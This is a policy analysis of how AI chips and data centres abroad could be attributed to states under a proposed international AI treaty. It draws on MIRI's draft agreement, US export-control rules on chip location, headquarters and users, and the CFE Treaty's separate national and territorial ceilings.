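Even without ceilings, attribution would matter if a state left MIRI's agreement. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must place all covered clusters on its territory under control approved by the Executive Council or permanently disable them. If the host state withdrew, the home state's enclave there would have to be disabled or placed under such control, even though the home state was still a member. If the home state withdrew, the clause would cover the 1,000,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory but not the 100,000 in the enclave, although a broader duty to show that it could no longer train dangerous systems would presumably cover the enclave too.

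Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger deterrent that they left out of the draft. States could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the treaty. This would deliberately create enclave clusters, and the register would have to name both the owner and the host, because the arrangement is meant to put one state's chips within another's reach.

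### Sharing information and settling disputes

Article X makes the technical body the central point for declarations. It would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other members would have no equivalent right, so Saudi Arabia might be unable to check whether France had registered a French hub in Riyadh. The technical body, the United States and China could each compare the two registers, but no article expressly requires them to.

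A member that suspected a violation could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. If the Executive Council agreed, the host state would have to give access within 24 hours. For a Private Hub, giving access could conflict with a promise to the guest country that nobody would enter without its permission. The inspectors would also need the approval of "the Party being inspected", which could mean the host state or the guest country. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on one state's territory, so visits to foreign-run clusters would count toward the host state's limit.

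Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a state that receives a query must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. Suppose a third state asks the host state about an unregistered enclave of 1,000 H100-equivalents. After five days, the host state replies that the home state is responsible for the cluster. The third state then asks the home state, which takes another five days to reply that the host state is responsible. Those ten days are most of the time the enclave would need for a prohibited training run. Asking both states at once would save five days, but it would not settle which state was responsible.

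The third state could then go to the Executive Council, which can ask the technical body for documents and recommendations. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The US and China can each block a decision by withholding consent, so the council, which MIRI describes as a possible neutral arbitrator, would hardly be neutral if the enclave belonged to a US or Chinese company. No provision requires either of the two states to list the cluster during the dispute.

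### Other proposals on registers and responsibility

Other proposals also leave attribution open, as MIRI's draft does. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found a register of chip locations in seven of them. Four set numerical thresholds for training runs or processing speed, but none sets a threshold for a state's total. The comparison covers only technical feasibility. It excludes conflicts over sovereignty and leaves dispute settlement for later research.

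There is a good case for registering chips rather than data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A list of every data centre above, say, 5 megawatts would include many without AI chips, and government sites that states would not want inspectors to visit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting declarations from organisations rather than relying on states alone. Companies that own or use large amounts of AI compute would declare which clusters they own and how they use the clusters available to them. If a cloud company rented a cluster to an AI developer, the cluster would appear in the cloud company's declaration of ownership and in the developer's declaration of use. This overlap would let a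 verifier check each declaration against the other, but the two would have to stay in separate columns to avoid double counting.

Baker and colleagues also consider whether the cloud company, its customer or a government behind one of them is to blame when someone breaks the rules on a rented cluster. They suggest requiring violations to be reported by cloud companies and host governments, which would probably notice one before an international verifier did. A report would suggest that the customer was responsible, while a failure to report would suggest that whoever should have reported the violation was complicit.

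This reasoning holds only if the host government can see what is going on. In a Virtual Hub, the Saudi provider might notice a suspicious job. Saudi officials could not normally enter a Private Hub, so their silence would be weak evidence of complicity. It would make more sense to require the guest country to report, but that country may be the one breaking the rules.

Baker and colleagues want every state that hosts large-scale AI compute to join an agreement, since such a state could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a member. They suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. A treaty would then have fewer host states to deal with, but there could be more enclave clusters, because companies from other states would have fewer places to build.

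### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no intergovernmental agreement counts compute by state. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) placed international proposals for compute governance at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary pact between President Trump and six AI companies. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also supported building data centres rapidly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

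Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. The same month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it. None of the reported terms would require a state to declare its chips. The existing rules that sort data centres by country are national, chiefly US export controls.

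## United States export rules that count chips by location, headquarters and user

The United States already attributes AI chips abroad when it decides who may buy the most advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its export-control agency, has considered where the chips are, where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, and who uses the chips. In January 2025 BIS also limited how many chips most countries could receive, which is probably the closest any government has come to the national ceilings in the worked example. BIS never enforced that limit, but the text of the rule shows in detail how its officials dealt with foreign-run clusters.

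### Country allocations and company authorisations

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 US partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those places without a licence. China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country, whether as large as India or as small as Iceland, received the same allocation for imports under ordinary licences.

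The allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 through 2027 combined. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using whichever number format gives the highest result. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, so each country could receive about 50,000 of them. A chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in both formats would count as one H100, because its 16-bit result is the higher of the two.

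For most buyers in these countries, BIS would normally grant licences until the allocation ran out and then refuse them. A government could get its country's allocation raised to as much as double by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips.

Large buyers could get chips outside the country allocations through two kinds of authorisation. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States or a partner country could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which let it build data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau. A company from elsewhere could apply to become a "national validated end user" if its government had an arrangement with the United States. It then got its own allowance in each country where it held the authorisation, which rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027.

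Universal users had no fixed allowance. Instead, the rule limited the share of their chips that they could keep in certain places:

| Where the chips are | Most a company could keep there | For a US company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one country outside the United States and its partners | 7% | 70,000 |
| All such countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
| Everywhere outside the United States (US companies only) | 50% | 500,000 |

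The percentages applied to the combined chips of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a company could not avoid them by creating a new subsidiary for each country.

### The same chips bought by a local firm and a US company

Suppose a local firm in a country with the standard allocation buys 30,000 H100s under an ordinary licence, leaving room for about 20,000 more. A US cloud company with universal authorisation then installs another 30,000 in the same city. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to such a company do not count against the host country's allocation. The country still has room for about 20,000, although it now hosts 60,000 chips, more than its whole allocation.

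The US company's chips count toward its own percentage limits instead. To keep 30,000 H100s in that country, it would need at least 429,000 worldwide.

The answer would have been different if the US company had no authorisation and applied for an ordinary licence. According to BIS, any licensed purchase by a company without authorisation counts against the host country's allocation. The Diffusion Rule also provided for favourable treatment of applicants headquartered in the United States. Together, these provisions suggest that the US company could have received its 30,000 chips and used up the rest of the allocation, and that local firms could then have been refused licences. The rule's explanatory text does not address this case.

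A local firm could also have kept its purchases from counting against the country's allocation by becoming a national validated end user. Several such firms could operate in one country, each with its own allowance. The country allocation therefore limited only one route for buying chips, and a government that wanted to know how many chips a country hosted would have had to count purchases under the firms' allowances too.

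Still, the rule avoided counting the same purchase against both a country and a company. It could do this because the type of permission determined which one a chip counted against, and a single agency granted all the permissions.

In the worked example, if one US company had owned all of the home state's 1,100,000 H100-equivalents, the 100,000 in the enclave would have been about 9 percent of its total, above the 7 percent limit. The company could have complied by moving 23,000 chips from the enclave to the United States, or by buying about 329,000 more for its US data centres and leaving the enclave as it was. A percentage limit does not cap the number of chips, so a treaty meant to restrain the total would need absolute ceilings.

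### What the allocations left out

The allocations covered exports from January 2025 onward, not the chips already in a country. The Diffusion Rule also let each buyer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS planned to add up only licensed chips, using the purchase orders in licence applications, so these smaller orders would apparently not have counted toward the allocation. A hundred local firms could together have bought about 170,000 H100s a year this way, more than three times the country's allocation.

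The agency also would not have counted Chinese-made chips that fell outside US jurisdiction. The rule covered many chips made abroad with US technology, but a country that bought Huawei chips might have had far more compute than its allocation.

A data centre may involve several companies, with one owning the building, another owning the chips and a third running the machines. BIS's rule made the owner of the chips responsible for applying for authorisation, and required the operator to have its own authorisation if it was a different company. A treaty could divide responsibility in the same way for projects such as the capacity AWS and Humain plan in Saudi Arabia. The home state would be determined by who owns the chips, and the operator would report separately.

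However, tracing ownership to the ultimate parent can give odd results. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, pointed out that the rule would have treated the Swedish carmaker Volvo as Chinese, because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it. Under a treaty with the same test, a Volvo cluster in Sweden would count toward China's total. If the treaty instead counted each cluster by its operator's own headquarters, Geely could build clusters through foreign subsidiaries without adding to China's total.

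### Licences for Gulf buyers

In May 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. According to the law firm's later analysis, industry and partner governments had protested against the rule's effects.

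Without the country allocations, exports to the Gulf depended on individual licences, which the United States had required for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, since 2023. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Measured by 8-bit speed, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to more than 70,000 H100s, so each company could buy more than the Diffusion Rule's standard allocation for a whole country.

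US companies obtained licences for the Gulf too. Microsoft reported in the same month that it had permission to ship to the Emirates chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. The US government could use its licence records to list the chips by location or by buyer. But these approvals came with no published ceiling on chips for the Emirates, so nobody outside the negotiations could tell whether Microsoft's chips reduced the number G42 might receive.

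Case-by-case licensing lets the US government adjust the terms for each buyer. But it would be a poor model for a treaty, because other members could not predict how many chips a state would be allowed or check that similar states were treated alike.

### How Chinese companies used chips in third countries

China's AI companies could use advanced US chips abroad either by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or by renting them from someone else's data centre.

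The United States has required licences for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. But the Diffusion Rule rewrote the provisions on chip exports, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some sellers could argue that the licence requirement had lapsed too. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the requirement had stayed in force, according to the US law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end chips. It is unclear how many chips went to such buyers in the year before the guidance, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

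The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips. If a Malaysian company bought chips and kept them in Malaysia, a laboratory in Beijing could still use them over the internet. Rules based on the chips' destination or the buyer's headquarters would not cover the laboratory, because both were in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said in the guidance that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to shut down their existing operations.

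### Attribution by user

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. Whether a company counts as Chinese again depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so putting a reseller between the data centre and the customer does not avoid the licence requirement.

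"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 47 times the cluster size at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for a year and ran them at half their peak 8-bit speed could perform more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations without crossing the US threshold. That is over 20 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

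The 12 million TPP can be in one data centre or spread over several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites that each supplied 500 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed the threshold only if they were linked. BIS's summary refers to companies in one place and "an entity" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would count together. Morrison Foerster's description of an aggregate threshold suggests that they would.

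The requirement also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies after it receives its chips, the owner, the operator or another party to the change must obtain a licence. Centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared must get one by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, if they want to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

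The same document restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the location-based licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A data centre can therefore face tests of location, headquarters and user at once. The table shows when new chips for a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence.

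| Owner of the data centre | Supplies 500 H100s to Chinese companies | Supplies 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | Yes, because of the location | Yes, because of the location and the users |
| US company | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements | Yes, because of the users |

If a data centre gives Chinese companies access to 1,000 of its 50,000 H100s, new chips for any part of the centre can require a licence, even if those companies never use the other 49,000. BIS only has to establish whether the Chinese customers' access exceeds a threshold, not what share of the centre to attribute to China. This avoids much of the difficulty of counting chips by customer, but the rule therefore produces no figure for China's compute abroad.

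### What the rule may change

BIS will review licence applications for rentals to Chinese companies case by case rather than ban them, so the rule's effect will depend on how many BIS approves. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. That estimate came from unnamed sources and assumes the most severe outcome.

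Laboratories could also rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. This would help more with serving models to customers, which can be split into separate jobs, than with a large training run, which needs chips that work together. Sites networked closely enough to share a training run would probably count as linked.

### Objections and replies

Industry objected to the Diffusion Rule partly on privacy grounds. SemiAnalysis argued that the rule would effectively outlaw confidential computing, because cloud companies would have to know what customers were doing on clusters of more than about 10,000 chips. The rule allowed customers of authorised cloud companies to run existing models, and restricted mainly the training of models above 10²⁶ operations. But cloud companies would still have had to distinguish large training runs from other work, so the exemption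 only partly resolved the objection.

Governments objected to how the rule divided countries. Only ten of the 27 European Union members were among the partners, and the European Commission protested that the rule restricted chip exports to the others. BIS argued that the allocations allowed countries to develop all but the most advanced models, and that companies wanting more chips could qualify by meeting security standards. This was a reasonable answer to concerns about national research programmes, but it did not address governments' objection to being treated differently from their neighbours in a single market.

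The November 2026 rule has drawn criticism for both its drafting and its content. BIS (2026) acknowledged that the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that the agency had not written itself. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre projects contestable, and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are added together before comments close on 19 January 2027.

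Host states have grounds for a more basic objection, because the rule affects which customers a Malaysian company can serve from a building in Malaysia and exempts the company's US competitors from one of the licences. BIS says the location-based licences are needed because chips are more likely than normal to be diverted from the five countries. It sees the control on renting as a logical extension of the existing limits on sales to Chinese companies, since a company can get the same computing power by renting chips as by buying them.

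That reply explains why Washington wants the control, but not why a host state should help enforce it. The rule relies on pressure to get that help. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls. A host state could respond by buying more chips from China. The United States would then know less about that state's data centres and could no longer use its chip supply as leverage.

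### What a treaty could borrow

A treaty could adopt TPP and the ultimate-parent test with little change. The Diffusion Rule would also have required authorised companies to report their chips, and those of their parents and subsidiaries, by facility every February and August. Such reports would give a treaty body the chips' location and owner together, which the register in Scher and colleagues' draft would not.

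The procedure for deciding between two claims would be harder to use in a treaty. Under the Diffusion Rule, one agency decided whether a chip counted toward the country's total or the company's, and the host country had no say. In a treaty, neither the host state nor the home state could settle a disagreement over an enclave by refusing a licence, so the treaty would have to name someone to decide.

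The United States also set no limit on the chips within its own borders, so its companies could meet their percentage limits by building more at home. This suited a policy of keeping AI development in the country. A treaty that limited every member would remove that option. Because BIS never enforced the allocations, there is no record of how accurately companies would have reported their chips or how often the agency would have had to correct its tallies.

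Attributing chips to their users would be most useful in a treaty as a restriction separate from national ceilings. A data centre in Malaysia could count once, toward Malaysia's ceiling, while another clause limited how much of its capacity could be rented by companies from a state outside the treaty.

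## The treaty on conventional forces in Europe: separate ceilings for owners and territories

A US tank stationed in Germany, like a US-run data centre in Malaysia, could count toward either the owner's total or the host's. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons at the end of the Cold War. In 1999 its members signed an amended version that counted a tank stationed abroad toward both its owner's ceiling and a separate ceiling for the territory where it stood. The amended version never entered into force, but its text shows in detail how two ceilings could work side by side. The original treaty was in force for three decades and produced several disputes over which weapons counted.

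### One total for each alliance

Twenty-two states, all members of NATO or the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty covered their land territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and set the same limits for each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's edition, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), also contains the statements that settled the early disputes.

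Weapons stationed abroad caused little difficulty under this system. A US tank in Germany belonged to one NATO member and stood on the territory of another, so it added one to NATO's total whichever country counted it. The allies divided their permitted total among themselves, allotting 4,006 tanks in Europe to the United States and 4,166 to Germany.

The system stopped making sense when the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its former members asked to join NATO. If the treaty had kept its two groups, Poland would have belonged to NATO while its tanks counted toward the other group's total. *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) reports that a negotiator in Vienna called this a kind of political science fiction. Russia wanted a single cap on NATO and a ban on stationing forces in any country that had hosted none in November 1995. In February 1997, NATO proposed abolishing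 the groups and giving each state a national and a territorial ceiling. The 1999 agreement adopted NATO's structure.

### How the two ceilings fit together

Thirty states signed the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) at a summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Istanbul. Under it, a state's national ceiling limits the weapons it owns anywhere in the treaty area, and its territorial ceiling limits the weapons on its soil, whoever owns them. The United States and Canada have only national ceilings because they have no territory in the area. According to *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, an overview by the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit, combat aircraft and attack helicopters also have only national ceilings because NATO refused Russia's requests for territorial ones.

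The table applies the agreement's real ceilings to invented numbers of tanks. Germany and Italy keep all their tanks at home, and the United States keeps 1,200 in Germany and 300 in Italy.

| State | Tanks owned | National ceiling | Tanks on its territory | Territorial ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,000 | 3,444 | 4,200 | 4,704 |
| Italy | 1,200 | 1,267 | 1,500 | 1,642 |
| United States | 1,500 | 1,812 | None in the treaty area | None |
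| Sum | 5,700 | | 5,700 | |

Each US tank appears once in the column for owners and once in the column for territories. This is not double counting, because the treaty never adds the two columns together. Each column separately gives the correct total of 5,700. An error would arise only if someone mixed the columns. For example, adding the 1,500 tanks the United States owns to the 4,200 on German soil would count 1,200 tanks twice.

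Exemptions aside, every tank had to fit under both a national and a territorial ceiling. Across all members, the national ceilings for tanks added up to 35,574 and the territorial ceilings to 36,217, so the treaty area could hold at most 35,574 tanks.

Each ceiling prevents something the other would allow. In the example, the United States could bring in another 312 tanks before reaching its national ceiling. If it put them in Germany and moved its 300 tanks in Italy there too, Germany would host 4,812 tanks, 108 more than its territorial ceiling. Both states would be responsible, because the agreement requires the host to limit what it admits and the owner to limit what it stations abroad. Without national ceilings, the United States could station thousands more tanks in Europe by spreading them over every country still below its territorial ceiling.

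Most states set their two ceilings at the same level. Both of Poland's were 1,730 tanks, so if it owned 1,700 and kept them all at home, it could permanently host only 30 foreign ones. To host more, it would have to give up some of its own or persuade another state to lower its territorial ceiling.

### Consent, transit and exemptions

Article IV of the adaptation requires a member state to account for and control every weapon in the limited categories, and to count it against a national ceiling unless an exemption applies. Within the treaty area, a state may transfer such weapons only to another member, so a tank that is sold is still counted, but in the buyer's total instead of the seller's.

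The agreement also allows foreign weapons on a host's territory only in accordance with international law, the host's explicit consent or a resolution of the United Nations Security Council. A host that consents must do so in advance, and its consent must remain in effect as long as the weapons stay.

Tanks on their way to another country do not count toward the territorial ceilings of the countries they cross if they spend no more than 21 days in any one country and 42 days in transit overall. They still count toward their owner's national ceiling. Tanks that cross the treaty area within seven days, starting and ending outside it, count toward neither ceiling. A state could exploit the 21-day allowance by sending one group of tanks after another through the same country. But it would have to notify the other members of each transit, so they would probably notice the pattern.

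Several other exemptions cover weapons that an army cannot readily use, such as those still in manufacture, in museums or awaiting disposal. The agreement limits some of these categories so that states cannot use them as hidden reserves. For example, a state may keep weapons awaiting disposal at no more than eight declared sites, and the total number of these weapons may not exceed 250 or one percent of its holdings, whichever is greater. Ground weapons on a peacekeeping mission under a United Nations or OSCE mandate do not count toward the host's territorial ceiling.

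Temporary deployments are a larger exception. Any host may exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, and many, including Germany and Poland, may exceed it by 459 in exceptional circumstances. Poland could therefore have up to 2,189 tanks on its soil. An exercise that keeps a host above its ceiling for more than 42 days becomes a temporary deployment, but the agreement sets no deadline for ending a temporary deployment. The states involved must issue updates every 90 days, and if the excess is above 153 tanks, they must also explain it at a conference of all members, which opens within a week. A state willing to accept the publicity could still leave its tanks in place.

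### Raising one ceiling by lowering another

A state may raise either of its ceilings only if one or more other states lower the same kind of ceiling by the same amount and all of them notify the other parties that they agree. If Germany wanted to host 150 more tanks than its territorial ceiling allowed, Italy could lower its own territorial ceiling from 1,642 to 1,492. The sum of the territorial ceilings would stay the same. If the United States supplied the tanks, it would still need room for them under its national ceiling.

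The agreement also limits how fast ceilings may rise. In each five-year period, a state may, with 90 days' notice, add 40 tanks or 20 percent of its ceiling, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of 150 tanks. A larger increase requires the consent of every other member. If a state lowers its ceiling unilaterally, no other state gains the right to raise its own, so unused entitlements can disappear permanently.

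A state's national ceiling may not exceed its territorial ceiling. Every member with territory in the area can therefore bring all its own tanks home without breaching a limit, as long as it has no foreign tanks on its soil.

### What the owner and the host report

The Protocol on Information Exchange, part of the OSCE agreement, requires reports from both the states that own weapons and the states that host them. Every December, each state lists its units, their locations and the weapons they hold. Every quarter, it reports how many tanks, armoured vehicles and pieces of artillery it has in each member's territory. Each host reports how many of its own and how many of other members' weapons of these types are actually on its territory.

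In the example, the United States would report 1,200 tanks in Germany, and Germany would report 1,200 US tanks on its territory. If Germany reported only 1,150, the other members would know which two governments to ask about the difference. Some small differences would be normal, because states have to report changes between quarters only when they reach 30 tanks, 30 armoured vehicles or 10 pieces of artillery, but a gap of 50 tanks would need an explanation.

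Comparing owners' reports with hosts' reports can miss errors. The reports give numbers by type, not the serial number of each tank, so an omission in one place could offset a duplicate in another. An allied owner and host could also agree to leave out the same tanks. Aircraft are harder to check because the owner reports where it has assigned them, but the host files no matching report.

Under the protocol, a host that lets another state use the space between its own holdings and its territorial ceiling must announce the maximum number of weapons and the duration. With 3,000 tanks of its own at home, Germany would have room for 1,704 foreign tanks. It could promise space for 1,200 to the United States and 504 to Britain, but it could not promise the same space to both.

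### Inspections and the Joint Consultative Group

Inspectors from other members could check the reports on site. Under the adaptation, each state must accept a yearly number of inspections equal to 20 percent of its "objects of verification", which are mainly military units and storage sites. An inspection of a US unit in Germany counts toward the US quota, while a search of an area of Germany that is not a declared site counts toward Germany's.

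When inspectors examine foreign weapons, the owner and the host normally both provide escorts. At a site with only US weapons under US command, a US representative is in charge of the escorts. Inspectors may enter a building used by a foreign state only if that state's representative is present. The owner remains fully responsible for its weapons, so it cannot refer the inspectors' questions to the host.

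After each visit, the inspectors write down how many weapons of each type they saw, and the escorts can add comments before countersigning. Any member may ask for a copy. A member can then raise a discrepancy in the Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the members that meets in Vienna. The 1990 treaty provided for two regular sessions a year, with extra sessions at any member's request, and kept the proceedings confidential. The group could discuss compliance and try to resolve differences of interpretation, but it could not impose an answer.

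Confidentiality had practical advantages. In *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, Koulik and Kokoski (1991), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that a count can be wrong because tanks are on their way to a repair depot. They worried that public accusations over a few tanks could damage the treaty, but also that ignoring small excesses would effectively increase each limit slightly. They recommended raising such cases privately.

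### Soviet weapons moved east or reassigned to the navy

The treaty's first disputes began before it entered into force in 1992. By the time it was signed in November 1990, the Soviet Union had moved about 17,000 tanks east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. This broke no rule, but it cut the number of tanks the Soviet Union had to destroy from about 24,600 to 7,575, the difference between the 20,725 it declared west of the Urals and the 13,150 it could keep.

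NATO governments objected, although some US officials thought moving the tanks farther from western Europe was useful in itself. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles from among the weapons it had moved. The promise was not legally binding and covered only about a third of the tanks.

Moving weapons between units within the treaty area caused a more serious dispute. The Soviet Union had transferred 5,457 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and pieces of artillery to coastal defence divisions, naval infantry, the rocket forces and civil defence units. It argued that the weapons in naval units did not count, because the negotiations had not covered naval forces. NATO replied that every weapon of the listed types on land in the area counted unless the treaty specifically exempted it, and that no exemption covered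 naval units.

US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh settled the matter in Lisbon on 1 June 1991. Two weeks later, in a legally binding statement at a conference of all the members, the Soviet Union agreed to reduce its holdings by the number of weapons its coastal defence and naval infantry units had when it signed the treaty: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. Those units could keep their weapons, but the Soviet Union still could not have more than 13,150 tanks, including naval ones. The rocket forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits, under an exemption for internal security forces.

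The statement also closed the loophole for the future. Unless an exemption applied, weapons of the listed types on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment", so a state could no longer take a tank out of its total by transferring it to another branch of its forces.

The parties also disagreed about what inspectors could visit. NATO expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects of verification, but its first declaration listed 895. Inspection quotas depended on this number, so the other members could carry out far fewer inspections than they had planned. Soviet officials said they had merged some units, withdrawn others from eastern Europe and removed the weapons limited by the treaty from many more. The Joint Consultative Group discussed the discrepancy at its first session, and the Soviet Union later raised its figure to 910.

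Koulik and Kokoski note that the United States also lowered its estimates of Soviet weapons as it received better intelligence, which considerably narrowed the gap with the Soviet figures. Some of the initial discrepancy was therefore an error by the state checking the declaration.

### Territory that changed hands

When Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence in 1991, their territory left the treaty area while Soviet forces and their weapons were still there. A purely territorial rule would have dropped those weapons from the count. In October the members agreed that the Soviet Union would continue to declare the weapons as its own and include them when calculating how many it had to destroy. Under the agreement, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office reproduced, inspectors would need the consent of the three Baltic governments. The agreement worked because the weapons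 had a known owner that was willing to count them.

Breakaway territories in Moldova, Georgia and Azerbaijan were a more difficult case. Separatist forces there held weapons from the former Soviet army. The three governments could not inspect or control these weapons, and the separatist authorities were not parties to the treaty. There is no agreed figure for how many weapons these forces held.

The 1999 agreement addressed this problem in Article IV. If a state could not exercise authority over weapons, any member could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group or at a conference. That inability would not in itself release the state from its obligations. But the article required only that "a" state count each weapon, and did not specify which state when control was in dispute.

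Suppose Moldova had 150 tanks and separatists on its territory had another 100. If Moldova had to count all 250, it would exceed its national ceiling of 210 because of tanks it could not reach. If it left out the separatists' 100, it would stay within its ceiling, but no state would count them. Assigning them to a foreign government that armed or controlled the separatists would be fairer, but that government would probably deny responsibility.

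Nobody doubted who owned the weapons of the Russian troops in Moldova and Georgia, but the Joint Consultative Group still could not settle the issue of the troops' presence. Zellner and Dunay report that whenever the group discussed troops stationed without the host's agreement, Russia insisted that the matter was bilateral.

### Why the adaptation never entered into force

All 30 signatories had to ratify the adaptation. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia did. Ukraine approved it but never deposited the document needed to complete ratification. NATO members refused to ratify until Russia met the commitments it made at the Istanbul summit, which included withdrawing its forces from Moldova and reducing them in Georgia.

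In 2002 Russia announced that it had met the new weapons limits. NATO accepted this but still insisted that Russia fulfill its commitments on Georgia and Moldova. Russia said those commitments were political and refused to link them to ratification. It also objected that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had no limits on their weapons after joining NATO. These four states could not join the original treaty, which had no procedure for new members, and the adapted treaty was not yet open to them.

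The original treaty therefore stayed in force. At a review conference in 2006, Russia proposed bringing the adaptation into force by the end of 2007, but NATO members refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. In December 2007, Russia stopped implementing the original treaty, including its data exchanges and inspections, although the text allowed withdrawal but not suspension. The United States stopped carrying out some of its obligations toward Russia in November 2011, and Russia left the Joint Consultative Group in March 2015. Russia's formal withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies suspended their participation a month later.

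From 1992 through 2008, the treaty's members eliminated or converted more than 52,000 weapons and carried out about 6,000 inspections, according to the Arms Control Association.

### How far the counting design was to blame

The dual ceilings never came into use, so nobody knows how often owners' and hosts' reports would have disagreed. There is little sign that the ceilings failed because they were too complicated or led states to count weapons twice. The overall limits were not especially tight, since in January 2007 the NATO members of the original treaty held about 60 percent of the weapons it allowed them, and Russia held about 82 percent.

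The dispute over Georgia and Moldova was mainly about whether Russian forces could stay, not how to count them. But it involved a central part of the adapted treaty, which required the host's consent to foreign forces. When the United States tried to revive the talks in 2010 and 2011, Russia would not accept the principle of host consent or resume compliance with the original treaty. A dual count can work without a consent rule, but the host would then have to fit weapons it did not want under its own territorial ceiling.

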